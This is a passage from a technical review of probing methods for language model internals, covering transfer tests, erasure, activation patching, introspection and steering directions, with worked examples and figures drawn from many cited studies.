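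| Sentence | Vector | Mass-mean score, $2x_1$ | Widest-gap score, $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, long | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| Grammatical, short | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Ungrammatical, long | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Ungrammatical, short | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3 | −1 |

The mass-mean direction is $(2, 0)$, which is the direction of grammaticality. A linear probe trained long enough by the usual method approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which here gives the probe the direction $(1, -1)$. This direction cancels out sentence length, which helps on similar data but tilts the probe away from grammaticality. Marks and Tegmark get a similar benefit on new examples from the same source by using $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ as the score, where $\theta$ is the mass-mean direction and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors within the classes.

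A mass-mean probe has little capacity to memorise, but it can still pick up correlates of the property. If all the grammatical sentences were long and all the ungrammatical ones short, $\theta$ would be $(3, 1)$, a mixture of grammaticality and length.

### Grammaticality and probability

Li and Kim applied these probes to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. They trained each probe on one grammatical phenomenon, such as agreement between subject and verb, and tested it on others. A test counted as a success if the probe's accuracy was significantly higher, by at least five points, than that of probes trained on shuffled labels. On average, 55.9% of the tests succeeded, ranging from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1. Only 11.2% succeeded when the same kind of probe had to detect other contrasts, such as true against false statements or plausible against implausible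 events.

The standard for success is low, however. Accuracy on English averaged only 66.6% in the five models with the strongest results. The direction seems general, but it is far from a complete test of grammaticality.

To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary sentences, but the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points. They also removed the direction $\phi$ of other contrasts from the probe:

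$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi.$$

Removing the length direction $\phi = (1, 1)$ from the probe $\theta = (3, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, which no longer responds to length. Removing directions for plausibility, truth and similar contrasts hardly affected the real probes. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes left them unable to detect grammaticality, so the method can remove a signal that is present.

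In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish newspaper and book sentences from damaged copies, made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probes' AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79 in six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the average log probability of a sentence's tokens. On pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, probability did better than the probes.

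The rank correlation between the grammaticality probe's scores and probability was between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and dataset. A different linear probe could predict probability from the vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.73. The vectors therefore encoded probability, but the grammaticality probe's scores mostly depended on something else.

The probe could still be detecting a kind of likelihood, such as whether a sentence contains a single very unexpected word. Random insertions and shuffles create such words, and averaging likelihood over the whole sentence dilutes their effect. The plausibility results count against this explanation, since "battle" is also unexpected after "The actor won the". Comparing the probe with the probability of each sentence's least probable word would be a more direct test, as would testing it on nonsense-word sentences, which researchers have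 already used on syntax probes.

### Shortcuts that transfer too

A probe that transfers between datasets detects something they have in common, but this may not be the intended property. In *Rift* (2026), probes for deception transferred between subjects such as geography and science with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six tests. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so a probe that detected the game would have scored just as well.

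Datasets by different researchers can also share shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared popular question-answering datasets and found that many did. A transfer test can rule out only the correlates that no longer track the property in the new data, so the researcher has to say which ones those are.

### When transfer fails

A probe can fail a transfer test even if the model has a general representation, because training may have found the wrong direction. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. In dataset A, the second entry is three times the first, and in dataset B it is minus three times the first. A mass-mean probe trained on A has the direction $(2, 6)$ and gets every example in B wrong. A probe trained on both has the direction $(2, 0)$ and gets every example right.

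*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3. Probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, but their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes for correct answers scored 0.39 to 0.66 on new datasets when trained on one dataset, and 0.73 to 0.91 when trained on several together.

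A probe trained jointly on several datasets can succeed even if they share no representation of truth. If truth is $(\pm 1, 0)$ in dataset A and $(0, \pm 1)$ in dataset B, the direction $(1, 1)$ classifies both perfectly, although the datasets have no feature in common. Ying and colleagues also found such domain-specific directions, which predicted truth in one domain but did little better than chance in others. To rule out a probe that only combines separate directions, one can train on many datasets and test on another, as Fomin did.

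For harmful requests, there is good reason to think the probes were at fault. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. But the models may work this out only when asked, so the vectors given to the probes might not have contained the answer.

David and Fomin's results suggest that detection depends on where and how a model is probed. After the user's message, they added an instruction to classify the request, and they probed the last token of that instruction. In Gemma 4, this raised AUROC on unseen sources from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction, which left little room for improvement. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved detection about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign".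 David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads actual harmfulness.

The probes are a less likely explanation for the results on language proficiency. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained on eight collections at a time, tried five kinds of linear and nonlinear probe at many layers, and included an instruction to assess the writer's level. Either the models have no representation of proficiency that holds across these collections, or the levels don't mean the same thing in every collection. Some levels came from several trained raters, some from comparisons by crowdworkers, and some from the course a student was taking, so even a perfect judge of proficiency might disagree with many of the labels.

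## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may correctly detect a property that the model does not use. The probe takes a vector from one layer, so deleting the later layers would not change its accuracy.

### A property with no use in training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one *control dataset*, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model classify the pairs. In another control dataset, every subject was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally many ordinary pairs.

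Probes then had to predict tense or number in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Tense | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent network | Tense | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Sum of word vectors | Subject number | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent network | Subject number | 81.5% | 78.9% |
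| Sum, random starting vectors | Tense | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Recurrent network, random starting vectors | Tense | 63.9% | 62.9% |

Most of the information about tense came from the GloVe word vectors the models started with, since the scores fell to between 61% and 64% when the starting vectors were random. Even then, the models whose task didn't require tense encoded it about as well as the others.

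The control is imperfect because the sorting rules agreed with the probing labels on only about 89% of tenses, so the control data probably included some present-tense verbs. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. They were less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

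### Erasing the property

If a model relies on a property, removing it from the vectors should make the model worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until the probe's accuracy is within one point of the majority-class score.
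4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its task.

The second step is a projection. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Suppose a probe for tense has learned the direction $(1, -1)$, so that $\hat{w} = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. For a past-tense verb at $h = (3, 1)$, $h \cdot \hat{w} = 2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, and removing the component along $\hat{w}$ gives $(3, 1) - (1, -1) = (2, 2)$. The table shows the same calculation for three more verbs.

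| Tense | Vector | Probe's score, $h_1 - h_2$ | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| past | (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| past | (−1, −3) | 2 | (−2, −2) |
| present | (0, 2) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| present | (−2, 0) | −2 | (−1, −1) |

The old probe now gives every verb a score of 0. A newly trained linear probe does no better, because the vectors for both tenses average $(0, 0)$ and ordinary training leaves the probe's weights at zero. The procedure would stop here, even though the past-tense vectors are still twice as far from zero as the present-tense ones. An MLP could use this difference to separate the tenses perfectly, and so could the model's later layers.

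Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only linearly encoded information. Removing nonlinearly encoded information is harder. *Refit the Probe* cites an attempt in which one nonlinear probe could still recover information that had been hidden from another.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's last layer, where vectors have 768 entries. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. To check that the drop in accuracy didn't come merely from removing so many directions, they also removed the same number of random directions.

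| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The result for part of speech is good evidence that BERT uses this information, since removing random dimensions did much less harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because erasing that information left only 30 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much harm. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could find the starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common class. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in an earlier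 layer.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. Erasing part of speech harmed predictions of small grammatical words most, and in one case BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

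Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm done by erasing the property was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe reads accurately.

*Refit the Probe* shows that erasing only the direction of a single probe, as many researchers do, can leave the property in the model. Suppose a model stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Erasure leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still recover $y$ perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though $y$ is still present in both cases.

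In the small models of that study, new probes trained after such an erasure were as accurate as the original ones in every case tested. On two of the tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and tracking the order of three items, erasing one direction reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Erasing directions repeatedly reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while erasing as many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the models hardly used the information. The study therefore recommends training a new probe after every erasure.

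### Replacing the property

The other main test, *activation patching*, replaces information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property, copies a vector from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run's output moves toward the first's, the vector affects the output. The splice that made BART and T5 treat a second beaker as empty was an example of activation patching.

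A gentler method changes the vector only as much as needed to change the probe's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's vectors. This improved the model's predictions on sentences that test agreement, which suggests that the model uses the information the probe reads.

Erasing a value and replacing it can give different results. Suppose an entry of a vector is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. In a singular sentence, setting the entry to zero changes nothing, but copying in the value from a plural sentence changes the product by 2. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that neither effect limits the size of the other without further assumptions.

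Patching can also reveal information that the model uses but a probe barely detects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. Each token represents a small region of the image, and one extra token collects information for the final answer. They copied vectors between images with different numbers of objects and trained linear probes to predict the count.

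| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch with an object | middle | poorly | yes |
| A patch with an object | last | yes, over 90% | no |
| The extra token | middle | yes, about 90% | no |
| The extra token | last | yes | yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still passing information from the object patches to the extra token. Replacing the extra token's vector there has little effect because later layers keep adding to it. By the last layers the transfer is over, so the count in the object patches no longer matters. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary, and they tested only one small vision model.

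### Objections to interventions

An intervention can push a vector outside the range the model normally produces. A change in the output then shows what the model can be made to do, but not how it normally works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that the vectors that changed the answers of a Qwen model and a Llama model were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change at that layer. When scaled down to natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of patching every layer.

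Patching avoids part of this problem because it copies vectors from real inputs, although the combination of old and new vectors may still be unnatural. For other interventions, researchers can compare the effect to that of random changes of the same size. *Refit the Probe* makes a stricter comparison, using random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. Erasing these random directions reduced the models' performance by at most 0.4%.

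An erasure may also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied BERT with the correct labels after the erasure and retrained its output layer. If the erasure had removed only part of speech, the labels should restore accuracy. Accuracy recovered to 97%, exceeding the original 94% because the retraining and the extra labels were themselves helpful. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 74%, so that erasure had removed other information too.

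A third objection is that an intervention can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Refit the Probe* credits this point to Makelov and colleagues (2024). Suppose a vector's first entry is 1 or −1 depending on the property, but the next layer ignores it. The next layer reads only the second entry, which is always 0 in ordinary text. A researcher wants to change $(-1, 0)$ into a vector with the other value of the property, and replaces only its component along $(1, 1)$ with that of $(1, 0)$. The result is

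$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second entry is now 1 and the output changes, which makes it look as though the model was already using the property. Replacing the whole vector would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged, so it is a useful check, but it also replaces everything else the vector encodes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recommends recording both the outputs and the vectors that an intervention produces, because those vectors determine which explanations the experiment can tell apart.

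An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at one layer did not change a model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that this edit faded within a few layers, whereas an edit made across a range of layers lasted until the output. The single-layer result alone might have suggested that the model didn't use the property.

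One safeguard is to decide beforehand how to check that the intervention works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model's written reasoning toward another answer. The method failed its preset check, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the model uses what the probe reads. A second, exploratory intervention greatly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

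### What a model can report

Researchers can also ask the model about its own state and compare its answer with the probe's, instead of changing a vector along the probe's direction. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues did this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026). They gave OLMo 3 (32 billion weights) nine short numbered sentences and, while it processed one of them, added the same vector to the representation of each of that sentence's tokens. Later in the prompt, they asked the model which sentence had been altered. A linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the vector of the prompt's last token.

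| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%, so early in training the model's answers were no better than guesses, even though the probe could decode the information almost perfectly at the token where the model had to answer. The model may have had no way to use the information to answer, or it may not yet have been able to follow the question. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model received none.

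The probe's success depended little on the model's training. With random weights in the model, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate test that included no question, probes on random networks located the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text. The architecture apparently carries traces of a strong disturbance forward even without training.

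The released model's answers depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they added it at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they added a disturbance of the same relative strength six layers later. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model can't report such changes. Rubin and colleagues point out that the model may not rely on the features the probe found, even if it scores well. Erasing those features and asking the model again would test that reliance more directly.

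The gap between probe and answer also appears without artificial disturbances. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models can tell who is meant to act in sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where Anna is the one leaving. In a model with 14 billion weights, a probe was always right, while the model's own answers were right 79.2% of the time.

### Reading and steering

Researchers often use a probe's direction to steer a model, by adding it to the model's vectors. But the best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. In the earlier example with grammaticality along $(1, 0)$ and sentence length along $(0.5, 0.5)$, the trained probe cancelled out length with the direction

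$$(1, -1) = 2 \cdot (1, 0) - 2 \cdot (0.5, 0.5),$$

so adding the probe's direction to a vector makes the sentence "more grammatical" and "shorter" at once.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference in three language models. They compared a range of directions, from one that corrects strongly for other variation in the vectors to the difference between the two classes' averages. They set each direction's steering strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probing directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between averages. The best steering direction was always closer to the difference between averages than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21% to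 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for changing the model's output. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best layer for probing was the last of 28. Adding a direction for joy there raised the measured probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding directions at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares four layers with one. Using a single earlier layer raised the probability by 0.15, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

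In another of their models, the order was reversed, with the best probing layer before the best steering layer. But probe accuracy and the benefit of steering are sometimes related. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in speech models and found a rank correlation between the two of 0.64 for speakers' age in HuBERT, but 0.00 for speakers' sex in the model Whisper. A probe can sometimes help researchers find a good layer for steering, but they have to test that layer.

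There may be no good way to steer a property that a probe can read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) started from probes that could predict whether an answer would be correct and tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between averages and three trained components. None consistently made the model more successful, though the tests were small. This may be because a vector can show that a question is hard without containing anything that would help to answer it.

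### What a probe is good for without evidence of use

Some purposes don't require the model to use the information a probe finds. A probe that warns of harmful requests only has to be accurate on the requests it will encounter. The model also doesn't need to use the information when another system takes its vectors as input. Ravichander and colleagues note that the vectors' contents matter in that case, regardless of how the information got there.

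Probes can also extract information that other methods only help to locate. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about how to move through a grid. They used a method that translates vectors into words the model is disposed to produce to find places where words about direction were prominent. At those places, a linear probe predicted the model's chosen move with 80.0% accuracy. Reading the move directly from the translated words gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Dimofte and colleagues treat the probe's accuracy only as a measure of how well the move can be decoded, and do not claim that the model uses what the probe reads.

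Probes can help researchers find out what information a model uses by narrowing down what to test. Erasure needs directions to remove, which a probe can supply. In the Othello work, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" supplied the directions that were used to change the model's moves. Elazar and colleagues argue that a failed probe also narrows the search, because a model can't use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. This holds only if the probe can decode the information in every form the model can use.
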